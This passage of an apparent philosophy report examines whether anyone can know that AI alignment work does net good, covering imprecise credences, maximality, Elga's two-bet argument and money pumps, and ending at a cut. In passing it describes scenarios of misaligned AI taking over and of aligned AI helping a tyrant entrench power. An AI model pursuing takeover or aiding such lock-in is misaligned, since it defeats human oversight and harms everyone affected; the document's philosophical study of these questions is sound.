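# Dynamic choice objections to cluelessness about whether AI alignment work helps

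## What does it mean to be clueless about whether alignment work helps?

AI alignment work is research and related effort to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, without harmful aims of their own. Most people who fund or do this work think it makes the future better. Some philosophers and researchers doubt that anyone is justified in believing this. They think the evidence as a whole leaves open whether the work does more good than harm, and that the reasonable response is a range of probabilities with no best guess inside it. They call this condition cluelessness.

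One reply comes from dynamic choice theory, the part of decision theory that studies decisions made in sequence. According to this reply, someone who holds a range of probabilities instead of an exact one can make a series of choices that are each permissible but together guarantee that they end up worse off. To judge the reply, we need to know fairly precisely what the clueless person believes, how they are supposed to choose, and why anyone would be clueless about alignment in particular.

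### Credences, expected value and sign

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by one's credence that it will happen. An action's sign is whether its total expected effect is positive or negative compared with not doing it. Suppose a foundation is considering a grant for alignment research that would do 10 units of good if the research helps and 5 units of harm if it backfires. With a credence of 0.6 that the research helps and 0.4 that it backfires, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. Keeping the money counts as 0, so the grant's sign is positive. The sign becomes negative if the credence that the research helps falls below one third. At 0.2, for example, the expected value is −2.

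Nothing here requires the foundation to know how things will turn out. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, thinks cluelessness is still a problem, because the evidence about distant effects often fails to warrant any particular probability, and without one there is no single expected value to maximise. He thinks the difficulty is underrated by what he calls the Naïve Response, the view that cluelessness is no problem because expected value already deals with our not knowing the future.

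This is why philosophers use the idea of an imprecise credence (also called unsharp or indeterminate), which they model with a set of probability functions, none of them privileged. The set is called the agent's representor. For example, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in 1961 that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A credence of exactly one third in drawing red seems right. For black, the evidence fits any credence from 0 to two thirds, and someone with imprecise credences will not narrow that range further.

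If the foundation now has a representor whose functions put the probability that the research helps anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the grant's expected value ranges from −2 to 4. The expected value is positive on some functions and negative on others, so the foundation is clueless about the grant. On the view at issue, the evidence and sound principles of reasoning don't determine a single figure, so the range doesn't represent uncertainty about a true figure that more thought would uncover.

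### Two rules for choosing with a range

When each option has many expected values instead of one, we can't simply choose the option with the highest expected value. Two replacements for this rule matter later in this report.

The more permissive rule is maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected value under every function in the representor. Under this rule, the foundation may either make the grant or keep the money, since each does better under some functions. Maximality compares options under each function separately, so overlapping ranges of expected value aren't enough to make both options permissible. Suppose the foundation could also send the grant through an intermediary that wastes one unit of value whatever happens. The expected value of that option runs from −3 to 3, which overlaps with the direct grant's range of −2 to 4. But the direct grant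 is better by one unit under every function, so using the intermediary is impermissible.

Mogensen concedes an odd feature of maximality, which is that an option can be permissible without being best under any probability function. For example, a grant of half the size with a fixed cost of 0.1 has an expected value of −1.1 at a probability of 0.2, which is worse than keeping the money, and 1.9 at a probability of 0.6, which is worse than the full grant. It isn't best at any probability in between either, but it is still permissible because neither alternative is better across the whole range. A stricter rule would permit only options that are best under at least one function. Mogensen finds drawbacks in that rule too, and concludes only that maximality is too plausible to rule out. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require attributing a preference to an agent who has none.

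Maximin expected utility is the cautious alternative, which chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the representor is highest. The grant's lowest value is −2 and the money's is 0, so the foundation keeps the money. It would still do so if the top of the range rose from 0.6 to 0.99, because only the lowest value matters. Mogensen thinks this is far more pessimistic than rationality could require. But the rule does fit the way many people bet on Ellsberg's urn. Offered $100 on red or $100 on black, they take red, where the expected payout is exactly $33.33, over black, where it could be anything from $0 to $66.67. Offered $100 on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", they take "black or yellow", where the expected payout is exactly $66.67. No single probability function can justify both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires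 the reverse. Maximin requires both choices, while maximality merely allows them.

In *Cluelessness*, a 2016 paper that started much of the current debate, Hilary Greaves also considers a rule on which an option is permissible only if no alternative beats it under any credence function. In a case of cluelessness, this rule permits no option, including doing nothing.

### Incomparable is not the same as equally good

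The foundation can lack a preference between the grant and the money without finding them equally good. If it did find them equally good, it could toss a coin. We can test whether it does by improving one option slightly and seeing whether the improvement settles the choice.

Suppose a donor offers to add half a unit of value to the grant, whatever happens. A foundation with a precise credence of one third had valued the grant at exactly 0 and was indifferent, so it should now make the grant. For the foundation with the wide representor, the range of values shifts from [−2, 4] to [−1.5, 4.5]. The range still includes zero, so this foundation still has no view on which option is better. The two options are incomparable for it, meaning that neither is better, they aren't equally good, and a small improvement to one doesn't settle the comparison. A large enough improvement would settle it, and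 here adding more than 2 units makes the grant better under every credence function in the representor.

So cluelessness doesn't require the reasons for and against alignment work to balance exactly. An exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence, and the next piece of evidence would upset it. Incomparability is much less sensitive to new evidence. It also means that the clueless person's preferences violate completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

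Under maximality, a project that is certain to do good isn't always better than one whose sign is open, which is strange given how people usually talk about doing good. Suppose a third project yields exactly 1 unit under every function. That project is better than doing nothing, and the alignment grant isn't, since its sign is open. But the reliable project and the grant are still incomparable, because 1 lies inside the grant's range of −2 to 4. DiGiovanni (2025) draws attention to cases of this form in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. So under maximality, it isn't obvious that people should look for projects that are certain to have a positive sign.

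### Simple and complex cluelessness

Worries about unpredictable consequences predate worries about AI, and one version of them is much less threatening than it looks. James Lenman argued in 2000 that if what matters about an action is its consequences, then all of them matter, including those centuries away. Mogensen retells a story about Johann Kühberger, who as a boy reportedly pulled another boy out of the Danube and said that the boy was Adolf Hitler.

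Small acts have this effect too, not only dramatic rescues. Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road, which shifts the timing of other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child. Everything that child does, and all that follows from it, then traces back to the pause. Greaves shows why we shouldn't expect these effects to cancel out over time. If each effect is an independent step of the same size, up or down, their sum behaves like a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will have better consequences than walking on.

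But the choice should depend on expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. If we give both stories in each pair equal credence, the far-off effects cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because of its foreseeable benefit to her. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and regards them as harmless.

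Lenman would object that this relies on a principle of indifference, which tells one to give equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, that principle is inconsistent. If one knows nothing about the colour of a book, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves accepts this but replies that some restricted form of the principle must be true, because ordinary statistical reasoning in medicine relies on it, and that the mirror-image stories are as clear a case for applying it as one could find. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between kinds of case fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

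Greaves worries about what she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when there are some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be better than its alternative's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is giving away bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, though researchers disagree about how much and even in which direction, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments that the world is overpopulated don't mirror the arguments that it is underpopulated, so no principle of indifference will make them cancel. Greaves tentatively proposes describing this situation with imprecise credences, but she allows that the orthodox answer, on which a rational agent settles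 on a precise credence and acts on it, may be correct.

Mogensen adds maximality to this description. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, whose bednets can save a young child's life for roughly $4,500, with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special day. The bednets do more good if one considers only the direct benefits to children, but even a minute change in the probability of human extinction could outweigh those benefits, and nobody knows whether bednets raise or lower that probability. He argues that some functions in a reasonable representor will therefore favour Make-A-Wish, so an impartial donor who follows maximality need not prefer the bednets. He expects efforts aimed directly at the long-term future, including those against risks from AI, to fare no better, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. He is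 still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but says he doesn't know how to defend them.

If alignment work is a case of cluelessness, it is a case of complex cluelessness. Funding safety research might have the effect its funders intend, but it might also do damage through identifiable mechanisms. Nobody's doubt about alignment work comes from chance effects on who gets born.

### The argument from unawareness

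Anthony DiGiovanni has made the fullest case for cluelessness about projects like alignment. He has developed it over a series of posts, and *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates it as three premises. The case concerns preferences that rest on an impartial comparison of consequences, which counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live.

Under the normative premise, someone is justified in preferring alignment work to some alternative on these grounds only if they in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences of both options, would assign alignment work the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the work seems sensible or that a good rule of thumb favours it, unless there is reason to believe that the rule tracks this expected value.

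The conceptual premise is that if one's grasp of the possible consequences is coarse enough, one has no argument for expecting the idealised verdict to be higher for either option, or equal for both. The options are then incomparable. DiGiovanni splits this into two claims that a critic could attack separately: one shouldn't represent options with exact expected values, and one shouldn't always force a best guess, even an informal one, about which option is better.

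According to the empirical premise, people's grasp of consequences is that coarse for any pair of actions. The main reason is what he calls unawareness. Nobody has thought of some possible outcomes, and people have thought of others only under headings like "misaligned AI takes over", which covers a huge variety of futures. The AI might fill the reachable universe with paperclips, or it might leave humanity one per cent of it. Someone could give the paperclip outcome a weight of 0.8 and the milder takeover 0.2, or reverse the weights, and in his view the evidence doesn't single out either weighting as correct.

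These premises imply that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. This conclusion covers far more than alignment work. But critics sometimes miss that honesty, compassion and duties to particular people can still guide someone who is clueless about total consequences, so the conclusion doesn't imply that nothing matters.

DiGiovanni argues that the same reasoning doesn't make people clueless about everyday choices such as what to eat for lunch, because coarseness comes in degrees. A person eating a sandwich understands the relevant mechanisms and has safely eaten many sandwiches before. People become clueless, he says, when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

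### How alignment work could do harm

The abstract argument would have little bearing on alignment work if nobody could say how that work might backfire. The work could backfire in several ways, and DiGiovanni's 2025 essay covers most of them.

Research that makes AI systems more controllable can also make them more useful, and so speed up the development of the capabilities it was supposed to make safe. Companies that adopt safety measures may become complacent and deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. A researcher drawn into one line of safety work might have reduced the risk more by doing something else. And a change in the competition between developers could raise the chance of a war fought with new weapons, which might do more damage than the safety work prevents.

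The remaining route concerns whose values win. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe an authoritarian leader who uses an AI police force and army to end opposition, then hands power to a superintelligent successor built to share the leader's goals. Such a regime might last as long as civilisation does. They present this as a danger of advanced AI, not of alignment research. But such a leader would need AI systems that faithfully do what their controller intends, so success at alignment in the narrow sense could help to lock in worse values.

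The evidence that alignment work helps consists of estimates and arguments, not measurements. In an estimate they consider conservative, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. That would cut the total risk by 0.001 percentage points. On their main estimate of how many people might live in the future, every $100 would then be as valuable as saving a trillion lives. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such figures. More recent defences also rely on argument. In a 2026 post, DiGiovanni cites Shulman, Adelstein and Carlsmith as arguing that reducing existential risk still looks good after accounting for stranger considerations, but he complains that nobody has spelled out the case carefully enough.

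The evidence that alignment work does harm is mostly historical. People trying to improve the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether their work helped or harmed. Those who first warned about dangerous AI may have encouraged the founding of companies that now race to build it, and their descriptions of scheming machines may have ended up in the training data of new models. People dispute whether these effects outweighed the good that the warnings did. DiGiovanni (2026) acknowledges that disagreement here depends partly on differing intuitions about how far to extrapolate from past discoveries of this kind.

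A laboratory can test whether a technique makes a given model behave better, and a good result is some evidence that alignment work achieves its immediate aim. But that result doesn't bear on most of the routes above, because a technique that works perfectly can still speed up deployment or help a tyrant.

### A worked example

DiGiovanni uses a small model of a safety programme to show how the sign of its net effect can flip. He supposes that the future will settle into one of four lasting states, depending on whose values prevail: those of misaligned AI, of relatively benevolent humans, of relatively malevolent humans, or some other outcome. The programme matters only by shifting probability among these states, so its net effect is the sum of each state's change in probability multiplied by that state's value.

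In one pair of cases, the programme works as intended and lowers the probability that misaligned AI prevails by two percentage points. About half of that probability shifts to benevolent humans prevailing, and most of the rest to other outcomes. The two cases differ only in how good the future under benevolent humans would be.

| Whose values prevail | Change in probability | Value of that future | Contribution if the benevolent future is worth 2.0 | Contribution if it is worth 0.2 |
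|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect | | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The programme is good if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42 and bad if it is worth less. DiGiovanni considers values from 0.2 to 2. If the representor contains both ends of that range, the programme and doing nothing are incomparable.

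DiGiovanni calls the inputs wild guesses and says that is the point, since there's no reason to settle on anything more exact. That is fair, but a reader may still balk at the negative case, which requires a future shaped by benevolent humans to be worth less than a third of one shaped by an AI with alien aims. He argues in defence that "benevolent humans" and "misaligned AI" are both very coarse labels. It isn't obvious to him how the two would differ in, say, how much they reflect before fixing their values or how they treat other civilisations.

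Another pair of his cases seems more persuasive because it doesn't need that ranking. The benevolent future is worth 0.6, the misaligned one 0.1 and the "other" category −0.2. The programme lowers the probability of misaligned AI by 0.002. If all of that goes to benevolent humans, the net effect is +0.0010. If four fifths goes to "other" and the rest to benevolent humans, the effect is −0.0003. So even someone who is sure that a human future would be better than an AI one has to estimate where the probability goes to tell whether the programme helps.

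However, the way he assembles the ranges has a weakness. For simplicity, he treats the guesses as independent, so any value for one factor can be combined with any value for another. This allows combinations that someone considering the factors together might reject, and the remaining combinations might all have the same sign. He invites critics to show that a finer model would allow a comparison.

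### Is the range really that wide?

The most direct challenge to the empirical premise is to deny that any reasonable representor contains a function on which alignment work does harm on balance. One can deny this while accepting both imprecise credences and maximality. A representor on which the expected value of alignment work ranges from 1 to 1,000 is very imprecise, but the expected value is positive on every function in it.

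Greaves and MacAskill take roughly this position, without committing themselves on whether credences should be imprecise. They ask what one would have to believe for spending on AI safety to look worse than spending on bednets. Suppose there will be only 10^14 people in the future, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and $1 billion reduces that chance by only 0.001% of its value. Then $1 billion saves 10,000 lives, or 0.001 lives per $100. They think it would be unreasonable to hold this combination of beliefs as one's single precise credence. They also doubt, though less confidently, that any reasonable representor includes a function that yields such a low figure. If they are right about that, no reasonable representor includes a function on which the work does net harm.

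They also deny that unawareness changes much. One can add a catch-all state for everything one hasn't thought of and assign it a probability and a value like any other state. Discovering a new possibility might change the estimate later, but so might any new information, and that doesn't make it irrational to act on the estimate now.

DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how badly things could backfire. All three quantities in their calculation affect the size of the benefit, and none allows for the work making matters worse. He also asks where the value of the catch-all is supposed to come from. The possibilities people have thought of are not a random sample of all the possibilities. People who like to act may more readily think of reasons for acting, and communities pass around the ideas their members find interesting. Nobody knows the net direction of these biases, but that is different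 from knowing that it is zero, so we can't conclude that the unknown considerations cancel out. Discovering a new consideration should also change one's view of what others might exist, though it's unclear by how much.

Another defence appeals to forecasting. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions without tracing every causal pathway, and Lewis, a critic to whom DiGiovanni responds, argues that similar judgement should make guesses about the long term better than nothing. DiGiovanni accepts that the forecasting record is weak evidence in favour of such guesses. But he thinks one must weigh it against the biases just described and against explicit models with very wide ranges, and he sees no non-arbitrary way to do so. His opponents have more of a case than he allows, because the forecasting record consists of actual results, while the biases are conjectures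 about what might have gone wrong.

A rule that gives the correct width of the representor for any body of evidence would settle the dispute, but there isn't one. Mogensen discusses Roger White's proposal that the spread of credence should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, and a counterexample from James Joyce. In Joyce's example, a coin of unknown bias is drawn at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The evidence leaves open almost any chance for this coin, yet the right credence in each side is plainly one half. So the proposal is false, and Joyce offers no definite replacement. Mogensen admits that his own claim about how far credences should spread rests largely on intuition.

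The lack of a rule is a problem for both sides, but under maximality it is especially awkward for defenders of cluelessness, because a single function at the edge of the representor can be enough to make two options incomparable. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that there is only a gradient between plausible and implausible functions, with no sharp line, so whether an extreme function gets in may depend on an arbitrary choice about where to stop. That is awkward for a view motivated entirely by avoiding arbitrariness. DiGiovanni claims only that his representation is the least bad way to formalise a vague state of mind, not that it is exact. That answer seems adequate when functions well inside any sensible boundary give different signs, but it doesn't help much when the difference appears only at the edge.

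Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 entries in August 2026, and that Vinding's essay shared second place. According to their report, the judges saw promise in the winning essays, but no entry significantly changed their minds, and they withheld the largest prize. One shouldn't read too much into this, since DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges.

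Someone who thinks Greaves and MacAskill are right about the range doesn't need the dynamic choice objections, because for that person alignment work has a positive sign however imprecise the credences are. The objections are of interest to everyone else, since they don't depend on showing that the range is narrow. DiGiovanni classifies them under the normative premise because they give a reason to prefer one option that is unrelated to which option has better consequences.

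## How does the two-bet argument against imprecise credences work?

The best-known dynamic choice objection to imprecise credences comes from Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. It uses a pair of small bets, unrelated to AI or the distant future, to argue that a perfectly rational person never has an imprecise credence about anything. If Elga is right, no perfectly rational person is clueless in the sense defined earlier, because cluelessness requires a representor whose functions disagree.

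He admits that the view he is attacking is attractive. Suppose a stranger on the street pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Scarce evidence alone doesn't explain this, since most people also have next to no evidence about whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, and yet a credence close to 50% is clearly right. Nothing about the bag suggests a similar symmetry, and a faster computer or a better brain wouldn't help, so it is tempting to say that the right credence is a range, perhaps from 10% to 80%.

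Elga asks how someone with such a range should act. A person with exact credences can follow the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value. Elga argues that anyone who thinks perfectly rational people can have imprecise credences must supply a rule for acting on those, and that every candidate fails.

### The two bets

Let H be any proposition, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bookmaker offers someone Bet A, waits for her to accept or refuse, and then immediately offers her Bet B.

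She knows from the start that she will be offered both bets, and she knows their terms. Her opinion about H stays the same throughout, and she neither gets new evidence nor rethinks the evidence she has. She cares only about money, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to her. Whether she takes a bet has no bearing on whether H is true, though it might if she were a baseball player betting on a series she was playing in.

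These conditions rule out the innocent explanations for turning down both bets. Someone who refused Bet A without knowing about Bet B would merely have been unlucky. If she changed her mind about the weather between the two offers, she could justify each refusal by what she believed at the time.

There are four possible results. In the table, p is a credence in H.

| Choices | Result if H is true | Result if H is false | Expected value | Range if p runs from 10% to 80% |
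|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take only Bet A | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| Take only Bet B | $15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Take both | $5 | $5 | 5 | 5 |

Taking both bets earns her $5 whatever the weather, while refusing both earns her nothing. So refusing both is a dominated sequence, meaning a series of choices whose result is worse, in every possible state, than that of another series that was available. She doesn't lose any money she already had. What she loses is a certain gain. (Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Alan Hájek's name for the reverse, as Lennertz (2022) mentions in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, is a Czech book.)

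Elga's main premise is only that a perfectly rational person in this situation will take at least one of the bets. He doesn't claim that she must take both. If she were 90% confident of rain, Bet B alone would have an expected value of $12.50, which is better than the certain $5 from taking both.

Anyone with an exact credence who maximises expected value takes at least one of the bets. Bet A is worth taking if her credence in H is below 60%, and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions. The two expected values also add up to $5 whatever her credence is, so they can't both be zero or less. Even at exactly 60%, where she may take or leave Bet A, Bet B is worth $5 to her, so she has to take it.

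### What goes wrong with a range

Now suppose her credence in H is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected value of $12.50 at 10% and −$5 at 80%, so under maximality it is optional when considered on its own, and she turns it down. Bet B has an expected value of −$7.50 at 10% and $10 at 80%, so it is optional too, and she also turns it down. Maximality permits each refusal, but by refusing both bets she misses out on a certain $5.

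Her two refusals rely on different parts of the range. Refusing Bet A makes sense if rain is 80% likely, and refusing Bet B makes sense if it is 10% likely, but no single probability would justify both. Maximality permits both refusals because it applies to each choice separately and doesn't require the same probability function to support both. Isaac Levi, who worked out one of the main rules for imprecise credences, accepted this consequence because he thought a rational person has no duty to use the same function every time.

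If the bookmaker had instead offered her all four rows of the table as a single choice, maximality would have ruled out refusing both bets, because taking both is better by $5 under every function. It would have permitted the other three rows. So the problem comes from making the choices one at a time, which is why it belongs to dynamic choice theory.

Elga points out that a suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence, however narrow its range. Suppose her credence in H runs only from 49% to 51%. One bet loses $495 if H is true and wins $505 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Taking both earns her $10 for certain. But the first has an expected value of −$5 at 51%, and the second has an expected value of −$5 at 49%, so maximality again lets her refuse both. As the range narrows, the certain gain has to be smaller relative to the stakes, but it always stays above zero.

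Lennertz traces versions of the problem to Peter Hammond in 1988 and Teddy Seidenfeld in 1994, neither of whom treated it as decisive against imprecise credences. Elga later turned it into an argument that such credences are irrational.

That argument needs the premise that refusing both bets is irrational, and Elga admits that he has no further argument for it. He asks the reader to imagine someone who knows all the facts, cares only about money and still turns down both bets. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, accepts the premise and thinks that refusing both would be "a stupid thing to do". Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, thinks it would be irresponsible to rely on that reaction without reflection when a whole theory of belief depends on it. The premise is very plausible for someone who sees the certain $5 and turns it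 down. It is less obvious that her credences must be at fault, since she could have had the same credences and taken both bets.

### The two-grant case

We can replace the bets with grants. Let H be the proposition that a particular alignment programme does net harm, and suppose a foundation's credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. Other donors will keep the programme going whatever the foundation decides, so its decision doesn't affect whether H is true.

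Grant A funds the programme. It does 10 units of harm if H is true and 15 units of good if H is false. Grant B funds something that does good exactly when the programme backfires, such as a team that prepares to limit the damage if the safety research speeds up dangerous development. Grant B does 15 units of good if H is true. If H is false, it does 10 units of harm, because it ties up people who would have done that much good elsewhere.

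The board will decide on Grant A in the morning and on Grant B in the afternoon. It has read both proposals and doesn't expect to learn anything new between the two decisions. The expected values are the same as for the bets, with units of value in place of dollars, so the board is clueless about each grant. It turns down Grant A because the programme might well do harm, then turns down Grant B because the programme might well turn out fine. Either decision would look reasonable on its own, but by making both, the board has given up 5 units of value that it could have had for certain.

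Real grants rarely have two fixed outcomes, and finding a second grant that offsets the first so neatly would take luck. The case is still useful because a critic can accept the foundation's range of credences and its doubts about alignment work, and still object to how it acts on them.

### Rules that permit too much and rules that fix too much

Elga considers several kinds of rule for acting on imprecise credences and rejects each. He rejects the permissive rules, which include maximality, because they treat Bet A and Bet B as optional and so allow someone to refuse both. He originally put maximin expected utility in the same group, but Elga (2012) withdrew that charge in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

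Strict rules, at the other extreme, turn the range back into exact instructions. His example is the midpoint rule, under which one evaluates a bet using the midpoint of one's range. The midpoint of 10% and 80% is 45%, which makes Bet A worth $3.75 and Bet B worth $1.25, so our bettor takes both and gets her $5.

The midpoint rule avoids the dominated sequence, but it undermines the reason for having a range. Consider a ticket that pays $100 if the next object out of the stranger's bag is toothpaste. Under the rule, someone whose credence runs from 10% to 80% should pay up to $45 for it, and no more. If it seems absurd for the evidence about the bag to require a credence of exactly 45%, it seems just as absurd for that evidence to require a maximum price of exactly $45, so someone who accepts the exact price has no obvious reason to reject the exact credence.

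In the two-grant case, the midpoint rule also makes the decision depend on the exact ends of the foundation's range. Under this rule, Grant A is worth making if the middle of the range is below 60%. Suppose the bottom is 40%. If the top is 78%, the middle is 59% and the foundation should make the grant. If the top is 82%, the middle is 61% and it shouldn't. But nobody who holds imprecise credences about alignment thinks the evidence fixes the ends of the range that exactly, so using them to decide whether to make the grant is as arbitrary as picking a single probability.

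The midpoint rule also has a technical flaw. In his original paper, Elga assumed that someone who follows the rule bets exactly as a person with precise credences would. Sarah Moss showed that this is false, and Elga concludes in his corrections that the rule is even worse than he had claimed.

For example, suppose a programme will either help, do harm or make no difference, and the representor contains three functions. Each function gives a different result a probability of 60% and the other two 20% each. Every result then has a range from 20% to 60%, with a midpoint of 40%. The three midpoints add up to 120%, although exactly one of the results will happen. Someone who priced bets at the midpoints would pay up to $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if a particular result happens. If she bought one ticket for each result at $39 apiece, she would spend $117 to receive $100.

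The flaw doesn't affect what the midpoint rule implies about the two bets, since the midpoints for H and for its opposite always add up to 100%. Lennertz suggests that Elga probably had in mind a more robust strict rule, which picks one function from the representor and requires the person always to act on it. That rule guarantees coherent bets, but it is then hard to say how the chosen function differs from her credence.

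### Letting one's choices narrow one's credence

A defender of imprecise credences therefore needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still allows someone to refuse Bet B when nobody has offered her Bet A. Elga also wants the rule to explain both verdicts naturally, so that it doesn't seem designed just for this puzzle. He can think of three proposals that might do this, and he calls them global rules because they depend on more than the single choice.

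According to the narrowing proposal, a person who makes a choice narrows her credences by dropping from her representor the functions that don't support that choice. Refusing Bet A makes sense only if H is at least 60% likely, so someone who refuses it narrows her range from 10–80% to 60–80%. Over that range, Bet B is worth between $5 and $10, so she has to take it. If she accepts Bet A instead, her range narrows to 10–60%. Bet B is then optional, but she can no longer end up with the dominated sequence because she has already taken one bet. If the bookmaker had offered her only Bet B, she would still have had her full range and could have refused.

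The narrowing proposal gives the right verdicts, but Elga objects to how it gets them. Suppose someone's credence about rain is imprecise enough to permit wearing either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that isn't water-resistant. If she puts on the poncho, the proposal requires her to become confident that it will rain, and if she puts on the jacket, confident that it won't. But she has learned only what she is wearing, which doesn't affect the weather or reflect any special ability to predict it. Elga concludes that the proposal is wrong, because rationality can't require someone to change her opinion about the weather when she has gained no evidence about it.

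The objection seems to me stronger in the grants example than in the raincoat example, because a foundation's credences are useful to other people.

 

Suppose the board has turned down Grant A, and at lunchtime another donor calls to ask about the programme. On the narrowing proposal, the board should say that the programme is at least 60% likely to do net harm. If it had approved the grant on the same evidence, it should have said at most 60%. The donor would be right to ignore either answer, because the difference between them comes from the board's decision and not from any evidence about the programme.

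One could try to keep the good part of the proposal by separating what people believe from what they act on. Lennertz describes such a view, due to Moss, on which a person with a range of credences has to identify with an exact credence inside it whenever she acts. Her beliefs about the rain don't change, so the raincoat objection doesn't apply. Moss thinks people usually can't switch between these credences quickly or without effort, so someone who gets Elga's two offers in rapid succession will usually be irrational to refuse both. But the view allows her to switch later without new evidence. If the foundation decided on Grant B a year after Grant A, it might rationally refuse both, so Moss's view doesn't rule out all dominated sequences.

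The other two global rules are the planning proposal and the sequence proposal. Under the planning proposal, someone who refuses Bet A must plan to take Bet B and then follow that plan. Under the sequence proposal, two permissible choices can form an impermissible sequence. Elga rejects both because they make the status of refusing Bet B depend on whether Bet A came first, which the bettor doesn't care about.

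### Exact credences, but not one correct credence

Because he finds no acceptable rule, Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires exact credences. He is arguing by elimination, so a single good rule that he overlooked would defeat the argument. Chandler objects that the conclusion needs a proof covering every reasonable rule, and that Elga shows in detail only how the permissive rules fail.

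The step from action to belief is also open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, imprecise credences could still be the right model of belief even if there were no good rule for acting on them. Similar trouble arises when people face a sequence of choices between goods they can't rank. If Elga's reasoning worked, it would seem to show that no such goods exist, which is too strong a conclusion according to the encyclopedia. This comparison won't persuade anyone who already thinks a rational person can rank everything, but it suggests that the two bets expose a general problem about incomparable options, of which imprecise credences are only one source.

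Elga's conclusion concerns perfectly rational people, and he allows that a theory of imprecise credences might still describe how people with limited abilities should act. Defenders of cluelessness might appeal to this, since DiGiovanni's argument rests partly on outcomes that nobody has thought of. On its own, this would be a weak defence, because the foundation's board doesn't need unlimited powers of reasoning to see that making both grants does 5 units of good for certain.

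The argument's conclusion that everyone's credence must be exact doesn't imply that the evidence singles out one credence as correct. Philosophers call the latter claim Uniqueness, and Elga says explicitly that his argument doesn't depend on it. Two people with the same evidence about the stranger's bag might rationally have credences of 30% and 70% that the next object is toothpaste, as long as neither has a range. Elga acknowledges that requiring exactness while denying Uniqueness may raise difficulties, but he doesn't pursue them.

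Lennertz attributes to Jennifer Carr the weaker position that exact credences are always permissible, even when the evidence is unspecific. If Carr is right, nobody has to be clueless about whether alignment work helps, but it doesn't follow that those who are clueless are making a mistake.

The gap between exactness and Uniqueness matters a great deal for alignment work, because the grants a foundation should make depend on which exact credence it holds. Vasco Grilo (2026), in a post that shares Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, relies on Elga's argument to set aside the argument from unawareness. If Elga is right, the foundation must give up its range of credences. If it settles on a credence of 30% that the programme does net harm, Grant A is worth 7.5 units and Grant B is worth −2.5, so it should fund only the programme. At 50%, each grant is worth 2.5 units, so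 it should make both. At 70%, Grant A is worth −2.5 units and Grant B is worth 7.5, so it should fund only the team that prepares for the programme's failure. A foundation with any of these credences avoids the dominated sequence, and the two-bet argument gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

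## Can an agent with incomparable options be led into a sure loss?

Options can be incomparable even for an agent with exact credences. A foundation could know exactly how many deaths one grant would prevent and how many people another would lift out of poverty, and still think that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. Elga's two bets pose no problem for this foundation, because its credences are exact, but a money pump does. A money pump is a series of offers that leaves an agent with what it started with, minus a fee. The version in this section applies to incomparability from any source.

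Gustafsson (2022) develops this version in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments*, starting from someone who can't rank an apple against an orange. If his argument works, every failure to rank one's options is irrational, not just cluelessness.

### Two swaps and a fee

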